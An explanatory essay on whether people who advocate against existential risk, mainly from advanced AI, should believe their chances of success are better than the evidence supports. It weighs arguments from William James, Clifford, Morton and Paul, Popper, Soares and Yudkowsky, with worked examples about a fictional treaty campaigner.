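# Hope and accuracy in existential risk advocacy: the case for and against believing more in success than the evidence supports

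## What the dispute is about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are long-standing examples, and advanced AI now gets most of the attention. Existential risk advocacy means persuading people to take these dangers seriously and act on them, and doing the research that supports this. Many advocates think they will probably fail. They disagree about whether to let themselves, or the people they are trying to persuade, believe the odds are better than the evidence suggests.

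Advocates concerned with AI risk include campaigners as well as researchers who study how to keep advanced systems under human control. PauseAI, an international group that has called for a pause in the most advanced AI development since 2023, marched through London in February 2026 with a newer group, Pull the Plug. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

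Some insiders at the AI companies are also worried. In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. That September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

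These people's beliefs about the odds change how they live. In the autumn of 2026, the radio programme Marketplace visited a picnic in San Francisco where one guest had turned down a software job paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit at a third of the pay. Another guest, a protest organiser, had started crossing the road while cars were still coming. He reckoned that saving ten seconds was worth a one in 100 million chance of an accident, but said it would not be if he had a lot more time left.

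### Credence, hope and optimism

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. People in AI circles half-jokingly call a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe their p(doom). People who quote a p(doom) differ over what counts as doom, what period the figure covers, and whether to assume that someone will build superhuman AI, so two figures that look far apart may be estimates of different things.

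In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives his own estimate of the risk as a number, mostly because readers would learn less about his best guess from a phrase like "significant risk" and would have less to disagree with. His hope that the number is better than nothing seems proportionate to the uncertainty.

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 locations over 14 months. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Forecasts below 30% were not, and overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

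Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against repeated outcomes, because extinction happens at most once. People can still look at how a forecaster did on smaller questions and argue about the evidence. But calling a belief "more optimistic than the evidence supports" assumes that someone can say what the evidence supports, and informed people in this field disagree widely about that.

People can hope for things they don't expect, as when a patient hopes for a miraculous cure. On the standard account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible. Many philosophers think this definition is incomplete, because people want plenty of possible things without hoping for them. Some emotional engagement with the outcome seems necessary too. But many of these philosophers still agree that a person can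 hope for an outcome without believing it likely.

Milona (2020), in *Hope and Optimism*, argues that optimism implies confidence in a successful outcome and hope does not. But "optimism" itself has several meanings. Psychologists often mean a personality trait, a general tendency to expect things to go well, which they measure by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I'm always optimistic about my future". In ordinary speech, an optimist about AI is anyone who gives a good outcome a high probability, for whatever reason. The word sometimes means a bias. In *On optimism and pessimism*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalls using it that way in 2017, when he treated both optimism and pessimism as departures from what the evidence justifies. In this sense, someone who puts the chance of a good future at 99% is not an optimist if the evidence supports that figure.

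The dispute is about holding a higher credence in success than the evidence supports because doing so helps one act. This report calls that motivational optimism. Such a belief need not turn out false. Milona makes this point about what psychologists call positive illusions, which are distinctively irrational but sometimes come true. An advocate who puts the chance of success at 60% when the evidence supports 10% may well live to see success, but that would not show that 60% was reasonable.

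Few people can raise a credence just by deciding to, but they can do so through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want or need. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only to the extent that they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, distinguish the goal of being correct from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and note that one person can have both at once. Kunda's limit is probably weak in debates about existential risk, because when evidence is thin and experts disagree, it is easy to find a reasonable-looking justification for either pessimism or optimism.

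### Predicting, feeling, assuming and telling

"Having hope" and "being a doomer" each involve at least four things: what a person predicts, what she feels, what she assumes in order to act, and what she tells others. People in this debate talk about each as though it were a single condition.

Ines, an invented advocate, works for an international treaty against building superhuman AI. She predicts a 10% chance of success, meaning that humanity survives. If she is honest with herself, she should change that prediction only when she learns something about the world.

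Her feelings change for other reasons. Some mornings she wakes with dread, and on others she enjoys her colleagues and is glad to be doing this rather than anything else, but her estimate stays at 10%. She can hope on any of these mornings, because she wants the outcome and thinks it possible. A friend with a credence of 60% may be in despair over the 40% chance of losing everyone.

Ines is drafting inspection rules that will be useless without a treaty, so she works on the assumption that governments will sign one within five years. She would refuse an even-money bet that they will. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for planning and effort without believing it. Häggström has a milder premise of the same type, the "working assumption" that the chances of a good future may depend on what people do today, and he is willing to call acting on it a rational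 kind of optimism. If Ines's organisation asks whether to put some money into a backup plan in case there is no treaty, she needs to use her real estimate instead of her assumption.

In the evening she gives a public talk and tells the audience, "We can stop this." At a 10% chance of success, that sentence is true, because "can" means only that success is possible. But some listeners will think she means success is likely. ControlAI uses the same verb on the homepage of its *Superintelligent AI* campaign, which pairs a warning of extinction with "We can prevent this risk". The page proposes a prohibition on superintelligent AI without giving the odds of winning one. Whether Ines should also tell her audience the 10% figure is a question about her public statements, and it would remain even if her forecast were perfect.

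People's public statements sometimes differ from their private predictions. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account, and he did not name them. However, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with him about the danger in a reply and gave his own estimate.

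Weather forecasts can also be skewed towards pessimism. Bickel and Kim found that the broadcaster's forecasts of a low chance of rain were too high, and according to the statistician Nate Silver, the broadcaster admitted raising them deliberately. The meteorologists' own estimates may have been accurate, but the company changed them for the public because viewers treat a 5% chance as no chance and get angry when it rains.

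Separating the four shows that some arguments prove less than their proponents want. Even if Ines would be better off cheerful, that is no reason to raise her forecast to 30%. Evidence that frightening audiences backfires is relevant to her talk but doesn't settle what she should believe. The four do influence one another, and someone who tells a new audience "we can win" every week may come to think winning is more likely than she did before.

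### Small chances and large stakes

Poor odds can threaten motivation partly because people usually rely on feedback to sustain their effort. A runner sees her times fall, and a doctor sees some patients recover. Ines gets one result, perhaps decades away, and it also depends on the work of thousands of other people. Suppose that a year of her work raises the chance of success from 10% to 10.0001%, an increase of one in a million. She will never be able to tell that it did, and in all but one case in a million, the outcome will be the same as if she hadn't done the work.

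Two discouraging facts are mixed together here. The cause will probably fail, and her own contribution is tiny. Motivational optimism speaks to the first of them. If Ines talked herself into believing that the cause had a 60% chance, her year might still shift the result by only one in a million, and a person whose trouble is feeling insignificant would feel no better. (She might feel worse. If things are going to be all right, why not garden?)

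The stakes are what may make the work worth doing anyway. An expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. Count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and suppose that success saves all of them:

8,000,000,000 lives × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

So a year of advocacy that almost certainly changes nothing has about the same expected value as saving 8,000 people for sure. The one-in-a-million chance is invented. The true chance for any given advocate could be far smaller, and the expected value could be negative if her work does harm. Counting future generations would make the number of lives at stake much larger. Some philosophers distrust any reasoning that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, because a stranger could then extract anything from anyone by promising a big enough reward. The probabilities that make those cases absurd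 are far smaller than one in a million.

The sum uses only the change that Ines's work makes, not her 10%, so long odds do not by themselves make the work pointless. They can still matter, depending on how the work helps. Suppose her year of work improves the chance of success by a fixed proportion, one part in 100,000. At a 10% chance, this gives the same 8,000 lives. At 1% it gives 800, and at 60% it gives 48,000. If Ines had talked herself up from 10% to 60%, she would then overrate her project sixfold and might pass over a better one.

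The calculation gives her a reason to work, but it may not motivate her, and much of the dispute is about what will.

### Which error is worse?

Häggström asks whether excessive optimism about the future with AI is worse than excessive pessimism, or the reverse. Deliberately introducing a bias in either direction sounds bad to him, but every judgement about that future is uncertain, so people will err one way or the other.

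He sees obvious arguments on both sides. Excessive optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while the extra caution from undue pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. But an overly bleak message may lead researchers, decision-makers and the public to give up. He worried that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's very dark public statements in 2022 would have this effect, but has since come to view them more favourably. He also thinks undue pessimism does the most damage when success depends on people trusting one another to hold back.

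These two arguments concern different people. The reckless decision-maker thinks the technology is already safe enough, while the disheartened researcher thinks it is dangerous and that nothing she does will help. Encouraging her means raising her confidence that her work can help. It does not require telling either of them that the danger is smaller, which would reinforce the decision-maker's belief that the technology is safe enough. A single probability that things will go well combines beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and whether effort helps, which is one reason people can agree on the number and still disagree about whether optimism is a good idea.

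Three positions have formed around the question:

- Optimism beyond the evidence is justified, at least sometimes, because people who expect to succeed try harder and so make success more likely.
- Accuracy comes first, because people who believe or spread a picture rosier than the evidence will choose worse plans and forfeit the trust they need.
- Hope can be kept apart from prediction, so that an advocate can believe the bleak number and still find reasons, feelings and working assumptions that keep her going.

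Under the first position, Ines would raise her 10% estimate. Under the second, she would keep it and closely examine what she told her audience. Under the third, she would also keep it, but change her morning routine and workspace. She could hold the second and third positions together, as many people do. The sharpest disagreement is therefore between the first and third, over whether someone who honestly believes the chance of success is 10% can work as hard, for as many years, as someone who believes it is 60%.

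## The case for optimism beyond the evidence

The American philosopher and psychologist William James told the same story in two essays, "The Sentiment of Rationality" and "Is Life Worth Living?", collected in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). A man climbing in the Alps is trapped and can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels sure of himself, he will make it, but if he doubts, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, jump in despair, and fall.

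A climber whose life depends on his untested legs will turn out to be right whether he trusts them or doubts them. "The only difference is that to believe is greatly to your advantage," James wrote. He was arguing against the mathematician William Clifford, whose "The Ethics of Belief" holds that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. A climber who followed Clifford would think it sinful to trust his legs, and would die as a result.

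James also expressed the truth about the world as M + x, where M is the whole world apart from a person's reaction to it, and x is that reaction and its results. Nobody can work out this truth from M alone, and x depends partly on what the person believes. The movements of the stars and the facts of history contain no x, and James agreed that on those subjects what we would like to be true "can only obscure the judgment".

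James thought Clifford had also overlooked that the aim of avoiding errors can conflict with the aim of believing truths. Someone who believes nothing without proof will make few errors, but she will miss truths she could have had by taking a chance. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He saw no proof that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. An advocate who lowers her estimate to be safe is also taking a risk, because she may give up on something she could have won.

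Ines, the treaty campaigner, depends on thousands of other people to succeed, unlike someone alone on a ledge. James also gave an example of this kind, in which a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers believed that the whole carriage would rise with them, each of them would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Treaties are somewhat similar. A government that expects every other government to cheat has little reason to sign, so people who call a treaty hopeless may be helping to make it fail. The example doesn't show how much belief changes the odds, and a passenger who rises because he wrongly expects the others to join him will be shot.

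### James's conditions

In "The Will to Believe", James argued that people may let their wishes decide what they believe only when the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is what he called a genuine option. Such a choice is living, forced and momentous. It is living if both alternatives strike the person as real possibilities, forced if there is no way to decline to choose, and momentous if the chance will probably not come again, as with an invitation to join a polar expedition.

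In the preface, James adds two more restrictions. He defended a person's right to indulge a faith "at his personal risk", and he would not have preached it to a popular crowd, because he thought most people needed more criticism and caution. His lectures were for academic audiences, whom he considered paralysed by the demand for proof. He wanted to encourage the kind of bravery shown by Nelson and Washington, who considered everything that counted against them and prepared for possible defeat.

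Ines's choice is momentous, and a 60% chance of success is probably a live possibility for her, since informed people disagree so much. It is less clear that her choice is forced. The climber must jump or stay where he is, but Ines can believe that humanity will survive, believe that it won't, or keep giving it a 10% chance. James had little patience with the last option, and ridiculed the idea of an intellect that estimates every probability "by a vulgar fraction" and lets nothing else sway it. But many people who work on existential risk do estimate probabilities this way, which gives them a third choice besides suspending judgement and picking a side.

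The climber also has no evidence about whether he can make the leap. Ines has some, which she reads as supporting a 10% chance of success, and she would have to override it to be confident. The climber has no other way down, so confidence can't make him miss a better route, but it could make Ines neglect her backup plan. Her overconfidence may also harm other people, whereas the climber would be the one to fall.

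James's argument may not require Ines to change her estimate, because he measured belief by willingness to act. He called faith "synonymous with working hypothesis" and gave the example of a chemist who suspects arsenic in some wallpaper and has enough faith in the idea to test it. By that standard Ines already has faith in the treaty, because she spends her days drafting its inspection rules. James sometimes wanted more than this, as with the climber in the earlier essay, who feels sure that he won't miss. But much of what he defended amounts to acceptance, which Ines can manage while her estimate stays at 10%.

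### Demanding more evidence before giving up

The climber needs confidence for only a few seconds, but an advocate needs it for years, while bad news keeps arriving. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) defend a kind of optimism suited to this longer effort.

Morton and Paul think many people quit because they stop expecting to succeed, rather than because their willpower runs out, which is the usual explanation. A graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected, or a runner who injures her hamstring again, takes the setback as a sign that she won't succeed, and often it is. Most successful novelists were rejected many times first, but far more people are rejected many times and never succeed.

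Someone who chose projects only by expected value would switch as soon as another option looked more promising. Almost any difficult project will look worse than the alternatives at some point, so she would finish them only when she was lucky. Morton and Paul wanted to show how she could keep going without ignoring evidence or deceiving herself.

Their answer depends on what they call an evidential threshold, which is how compelling new evidence must be before a person changes her mind. Thresholds vary with circumstances. Someone who badly needs the bank to be open will want better evidence that it is than someone who doesn't much care. Morton and Paul first rule out any threshold that is bad for accuracy. They expect several to remain, because evidence about a distant goal rarely supports only one conclusion. A person may then use whichever of these best protects her against premature despair.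 The usefulness of a belief can affect how strong the evidence must be to change her mind, but she never treats it as a reason to hold the belief.

Suppose a student is choosing between English, physics and political science. One disastrous English paper may be enough for her to rule out English, but once she has committed to physics, one bad physics exam should not be enough to make her leave. She still responds to the exam by changing how she studies, and she keeps count of the bad results. If they continue, she will at some point lower her expectations sharply.

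Ines could reason in the same way. If a major government walks out of treaty talks, an observer with nothing invested might go straight from 10% to 7%. Ines might reasonably wait for a second bad sign. (Morton and Paul work with plain beliefs about how likely success is. They intend the outline to carry over to credences, but they leave the details aside.)

Morton and Paul's argument supports holding a belief steady, but she could not use it to get from 10% to 60%, because the higher threshold applies only to evidence that arrives after she commits herself. They imagine an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes and resolves to become a world-class middle-distance runner. Her resolution does not justify more optimism, because all her old evidence still counts. They rule out delusive optimism even where it would be useful, and a person with a high threshold will respond slowly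 to good news as well as bad.

Their case also depends on the disputed claim that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. If the evidence after the walkout supports exactly 7%, then Ines's estimate of 10% is wrong for a while. But the claim is easier to accept about human extinction than about most things, because experts disagree so widely about it.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a different objection, that Morton and Paul have trouble reconciling how a person reasons before committing with how she reasons afterwards. Oddly, the same news of a failed negotiation might be enough to stop Ines from joining the campaign on Monday, but not enough to make her leave if she had joined on Sunday.

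Grit can also be unwise. Morton and Paul give the example of a low-income student who perseveres with a class instead of dropping it, fails, loses his funding and has to leave college. People with so little room for failure may do better if they respond quickly to bad news. Morton and Paul were writing about poverty, but an advocacy group with one year's funding is in a similar position, and so is anyone who thinks only a few years remain to act.

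They consider acceptance as an alternative, which they call keeping "two sets of books", but object to it on two grounds. First, the person's outlook is barely coherent, since she would have to describe herself as hopeful while admitting there is very little hope. Second, caution is usually what justifies acting on something one doesn't believe. Someone may sensibly treat a ladder as unsafe while thinking it is probably fine, because a fall could injure them badly. Devoting years to a goal one expects to miss is more like climbing a ladder one believes is broken.

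In a footnote, however, they allow a possible exception when a person values success far above any other achievement. That is close to normal in existential risk work. Someone who thinks everyone may die is more justified in climbing a bad ladder than a doctoral student who could have gone to law school. So their objection to "acting as if" is weakest for people like Ines.

### Popper and Chomsky

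The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Myth of the Framework*, "It is our duty to remain optimists" (quoted in Quote Differ's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework*). He explained that the future is open and that we all help to shape it, so our duty is "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world".

In a 1991 lecture, printed in *All Life is Problem Solving* (2001), Popper said that his optimism "refers exclusively to the present" and that he made no predictions, so he was not telling people to expect things to go well. He thought the West had built the best societies so far, and that teaching the young otherwise made them despondent. He thought anything could happen in the future, including the end of mankind the next day. Past successes could give people hope and an incentive to act, but he did not think they made progress likely.

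An advocate cannot fully adopt Popper's view. He thought it wrong even to try to extrapolate from history, so he would presumably have objected to Ines's 10% as much as to 60%, but she needs an estimate to decide about the backup plan.

The same book contains an example that counts against the need for confidence. In a 1958 paper on freedom, Popper said that Britain and Switzerland had learnt to stand by freedom "even if the probability of success appears minute". He recalled that in 1940 Churchill did not promise the British victory, only blood and tears, and Popper believed those words gave them the courage to keep fighting. That is one philosopher's reading of one speech, and the British may have had plenty of confidence from elsewhere. But if Popper was right, people can fight hard without anyone telling them they will probably win.

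The linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky is often cited for a related argument. The quotation site Quotewise credits him with the warning that if you assume there is no hope, "you guarantee that there will be no hope", whereas if you assume there are opportunities to change things, you may be able to help make a better world. The site does not say where the passage comes from. Casleton (2019), introducing an interview with him about reactionary politics and climate catastrophe, reports the same choice, in which people can "abandon hope" or fight for something better.

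This is a good argument against treating the chance of success as zero, but Ines puts it at 10%. She therefore already has "a possibility" of contributing, which is all that Chomsky's hopeful alternative offers. The word "guarantee" also fits a whole movement better than one member of it. There won't be a treaty if everyone gives up on it, but the others might still win even if Ines despaired.

### False beliefs on purpose

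Unlike these writers, Nate Soares told people to cultivate beliefs they know to be false. In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Soares (2014) set out to promote "the strategic cultivation of false beliefs". He later became head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Soares started from the idea that people do not directly control their own motivation. He imagined a woman who wants to be a rock star. If she practises only for fame, she cuts corners and writes trite songs. If she comes to love making music for itself, she keeps practising and writes better songs. So she should change what she wants, even if her reason for changing is fame. Soares thought the same could hold for beliefs. He had found that certain beliefs made him more productive, but he knew they were wrong.

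Soares dealt with this by keeping such beliefs in mental compartments. One of them was "Nothing is Beyond My Grasp". He thought it fairly likely that, with enough effort, he could understand any idea anyone had ever had. Inside the compartment, he treated this as certain. He went there when he faced technical material far over his head, because certainty helped him in a way that his real estimate did not.

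In another compartment, he kept the belief that his willpower did not deplete. He knew that it did, and had written about how he coped with it. But when he began to feel tired while studying, he would tell himself that it didn't, and often the wish to stop went away. Telling himself "My willpower is not depleted yet" was more accurate but worked less well. He advised anyone who tried this to check the compartments regularly against what they really believed, and to be very careful not to let false beliefs leak out.

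His other, stronger device was what he called "willful inconsistency", which meant making himself fully believe something intuitively while rejecting it on reflection. He didn't confine the belief to a compartment, so it guided him whenever he wasn't paying attention. He felt in his gut that there were a fixed 15 years left (twenty elsewhere in the post) until the arrival of "unfriendly AI", meaning advanced AI that would be disastrous for humanity. On reflection, he thought this was one possibility among many, that the timescale was decades, and that life might carry on much as usual until he died.

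Soares wanted the false deadline to help him focus on one problem. Suppose the world should devote 30% of its research effort to problem A, 25% to problem B and the rest to eight smaller problems. It is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on A full-time than for every researcher to give it 30% of her time. But a researcher who takes on A knows that B is nearly as important, and her attention wanders. Soares could not make himself feel that a distant, uncertain danger deserved his full effort, so he used the false deadline to make himself feel as strongly as he thought the stakes deserved.

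This second device exaggerated the danger without making success seem more likely. If anything, a 15-year deadline makes success look harder. The compartments were optimistic only about his own mind and stamina, and he openly said there was a very real chance that MIRI's research would turn out not to be crucial. So the boldest defence of useful false belief from an AI safety researcher does not include the belief that humanity will probably survive. The general argument also doesn't favour optimism, because if motivating power can justify a belief, some people will have just as good a reason to believe that things are worse than they are.

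The timer would run out in early 2029. If unfriendly AI arrives by then, Soares's gut belief will have been more accurate than his considered view, but, as with Milona's positive illusions, its accuracy would not make the belief reasonable in 2014.

Soares did not recommend willful inconsistency to others even at the time. He warned of guilt, intense stress and much inner conflict, and thought he could manage it because he was in a very good state of mind and could back out. He later disowned the whole post. In a note now at the top, he writes that his past self was not skilled enough to "take the good and discard the bad" in such methods before knowing how to justify doing so, and that people can get all the same benefits without ever compromising how they form beliefs. He objected that the false beliefs were never needed, but did not say that the techniques had failed to motivate him. He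 has since explained how he thinks people can manage without the false beliefs.

A commenter on Soares's post had made much the same point. The commenter, a former wrestler, had a coach who used to say that you won't win if you can't believe you will. He thought a wrestler who relied on that would crumble as soon as a match went badly. He went into matches having already accepted that he might lose, concentrated on winning anyway, and won a few that nobody had expected him to. Soares replied that it was good if the commenter could get into that frame of mind without fooling himself, but that he himself got there by compartmentalizing. Both men were going by their own experience, so the exchange does not establish which method works better for most people.

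### Can anyone believe at will?

All of this assumes that people can acquire a belief because it would be useful. James acknowledged that nobody can simply decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln never existed, or that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars. We can say such things, he wrote, but we are "absolutely impotent to believe them".

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that we cannot believe at will because of what belief is, and not just because of a human limitation like being unable to blush on command. To believe something is to take it to be true. If I could acquire beliefs at will, I would know that I could acquire them whether or not they were true. I could then hardly regard the result as a belief, since I would know that I had acquired it for reasons unrelated to its truth. If Ines moves her estimate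 to 60% on Monday because 60% is more motivating, she will remember on Tuesday why she did it, and she will no longer be able to learn anything about treaties from the number.

James could reply that he never asked anyone to choose their beliefs at will. On his account, wishes can tip the balance only between possibilities that already seem real to a person, and a climber on a ledge can't pick any level of confidence he likes. The objection has even less force against Morton and Paul, whose student never decides to believe that she will become a physicist. She believes what she takes her evidence to support, and her threshold for how much evidence she needs is normally a background habit. People can change such habits deliberately, but doing so is unusual and takes effort.

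Soares entered his compartments at will and knew what he was doing, but he wrote, "I don't actually believe the things inside them." He called the state inside a compartment "local belief" and explained it as acting as if he held the belief, which is close to acceptance with a strong feeling attached. Williams's objection was about belief, so it doesn't apply to this state, and the state isn't a counterexample to it. Nor is it motivational optimism, since Soares's estimate never changed. An advocate who spent her mornings in a compartment where victory was certain, then left it at lunchtime to plan the budget around a 10% chance of success, would be practising an odd form of the third position, which keeps hope and prediction separate.

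The gut deadline is a harder case. It was constantly active and governed much of what Soares did, so it was a belief by James's measure of willingness to act. It probably wasn't one by the test of a bet, because Soares would presumably have thought about it and declined if offered even money that unfriendly AI would arrive within 15 years. Perhaps the fairest description is that he had trained a feeling. People can do that, as when someone gets over a fear of flying without learning anything new about aeroplanes. But this doesn't show whether they can do the same to an estimate they have worked out and use for planning.

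Williams also discussed indirect ways of acquiring a belief. He imagined a father whose son has almost certainly drowned, and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. A hypnotist might make him believe it, provided the father forgot having gone to him. Even then, the father would keep finding other evidence of the death, which he would also have to get rid of. Ines could manage without a hypnotist by working only with cheerful colleagues, reading the good news first, and looking harder for flaws in gloomy arguments than in hopeful ones. After a year or two she might well arrive at 60%. By then she would think she had reached that figure by following the evidence, and she would have no reason to check whether the belief was still helping her.

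## The case for accuracy, however bleak

A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old and badly built ship. People have suggested that it isn't seaworthy, which makes him unhappy because a refit would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come through many voyages and storms, puts his trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time it leaves port, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

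In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford describes a shipowner who sincerely believes his ship is safe, but only because he has stifled his doubts instead of looking into them. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity. Clifford argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had completed that voyage and many more safely, and merely "not found out".

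The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using a shipowner who profits when his ship sinks as an example of credulity. The complaint is fair, since readers may be condemning the owner's greed rather than his credulity. But if he had carried no insurance and had convinced himself the ship was safe only to stop worrying, the emigrants would still have drowned, and their families would have had nearly as much reason to blame him.

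Clifford thought the owner should have had the ship inspected whatever he believed, but he did not accept that an inspection would have left the owner free to believe what he liked. He doubted that anyone who already holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, can investigate as fairly as a person in real doubt.

James would probably have agreed with Clifford that the shipowner was wrong to trust his ship without inspecting it. James let wishes decide a question only when the evidence can't, and an inspection would have settled this one. The owner's belief also couldn't help make itself true, because confidence does nothing for the hull. Finally, James defended faith at the believer's own risk, but here the emigrants bear the risk.

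A ship already at sea is a harder case. Suppose it springs a leak far from land, and the captain privately thinks it has a 10% chance of reaching port. The crew will pump harder if they think they can save the ship, and they take their cue from him. His confidence can therefore affect the outcome, so James's argument for it applies. But a captain who persuades himself that the chance is 60% may delay launching the lifeboats, and if he is wrong, hundreds of people who had no say in the matter will die. Ines is in a similar position. Her confidence might help the treaty along, but if it is misplaced, it could endanger everyone alive.

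James could correctly answer that the passengers also die if the captain despairs. The risk to other people makes mistakes in both directions more serious, so it doesn't justify pessimism. But the passengers are unlikely to accept "I needed to believe it" as a reason.

Clifford's second example is closer to advocacy. On an imaginary island, campaigners accuse a religious minority of stealing children from their families. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the campaigners could easily have learned this. The islanders stop trusting the campaigners' judgement and no longer consider them honourable. So Clifford's rule also applies to people who exaggerate a danger.

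Clifford applied the rule to every belief because he feared that carelessness even in small ones makes a person credulous and leads his friends to tell him what he wants to hear. This seems excessive for a belief that one's football team will win on Saturday, but more plausible for beliefs about extinction, which affect everyone. Clifford did not ask people to wait for proof before acting. He thought they often have a duty "to act upon probabilities", because acting is how they get the evidence that may justify belief later. On this view, Ines can go on drafting inspection rules whether her estimate is 10% or 1%.

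### Comfortable improbabilities

On 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

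The post's April Fool's Day date left readers unsure how to take it. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. Daniel Speyer quoted the post at length in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular midwinter gathering, and admitted that he didn't know how seriously to take it.

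One of Yudkowsky's colleagues cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed. The title and the final answer were jokes, but the pessimism and the recommended frame of mind were sincere. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five of them had answered a survey about a year earlier, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 66% to 98%.

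Much of the post concerns one way of reasoning about bad odds. Someone has a clever scheme for saving the world and hears strong arguments that it can't work. She replies that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong. This can sound like good expected-value reasoning, because if her work matters only in the worlds where the scheme is feasible, she seems to have no reason to plan for any others.

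Yudkowsky replied that the worlds in which humanity survives probably don't look like that. If people in his position survive, it will be because their understanding of the problem turns out to be wrong in some helpful way they didn't foresee, and because they have the resources and clarity of mind to use the opportunity. Someone who has bet everything on one specific stroke of luck is badly placed to notice a different one. He added that such schemes tend to do harm because they divert resources and because their inventors have got into the habit of dismissing objections.

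Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky about much else but agreed on this. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who assumes so in advance will probably be wrong about what makes it easy.

Yudkowsky also objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They meet an unwelcome fact, assume it away because they would be doomed if it were true, and then do the same with the next one, usually without keeping count. Suppose Ines assumes that a major power will propose a treaty, that its main rival will accept inspections, that inspectors can find hidden data centres, that all this will happen before anyone builds a dangerous system, and that later governments will keep to the deal. Suppose also that each assumption has a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are.

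0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

Suppose someone's plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true. No single assumption looks reckless, but all five would hold in only about 3% of the futures she might face. Yudkowsky was worried about assumptions that were much less likely than 50%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of all five being true would be one in 100,000.

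Some working assumptions are still reasonable. Ines can picture a treaty while she drafts her inspection rules, but she makes a mistake if she forgets the 3% when she compares her drafting with other work or decides about the backup plan.

### Picking the wrong plan

Suppose a small organisation can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 20% chance of success and plan B has a 30% chance. The director designed plan A and is fond of it. She puts its chance at 50%, estimates plan B's correctly, and chooses A, which makes the organisation's chance of success ten percentage points lower than it would have been with B.

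Her confidence may make everybody work harder, but to make up the loss, the extra effort would have to raise plan A's chance of success by half, from 20% to 30%. If it raises the chance by a tenth, to 22%, the organisation is still eight points worse off than if a less confident director had chosen plan B.

The result is different if she overrates both plans by half. She then thinks A has a 30% chance and B has 45%, so she still ranks them correctly and picks B. If her enthusiasm again adds a tenth, B's true chance rises from 30% to 33%, and she does better than a director with accurate beliefs and ordinary energy.

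But few people exaggerate every plan's chances equally, because they have favourites. Some decisions also depend on how likely a plan is to succeed, not only on whether it is likelier to succeed than another. If the director is deciding whether to hold money back in case her plan fails, an error that affects every plan equally can still mislead her.

A whole research field can make the same mistake. In June 2023 Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a chart of how hard alignment might be. As Häggström describes it, the scale runs from trivial to impossible, and the steps between are building the steam engine, the Apollo project and P versus NP, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Olah thought people should spread their belief across the scale, since nobody knows where the answer lies. He also thought it was very important to narrow the uncertainty, because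 different levels call for different kinds of work. Engineers could improve steam engines by building them and seeing what broke. If alignment is more like P versus NP, persuading people not to build the dangerous systems looks like a much better use of effort.

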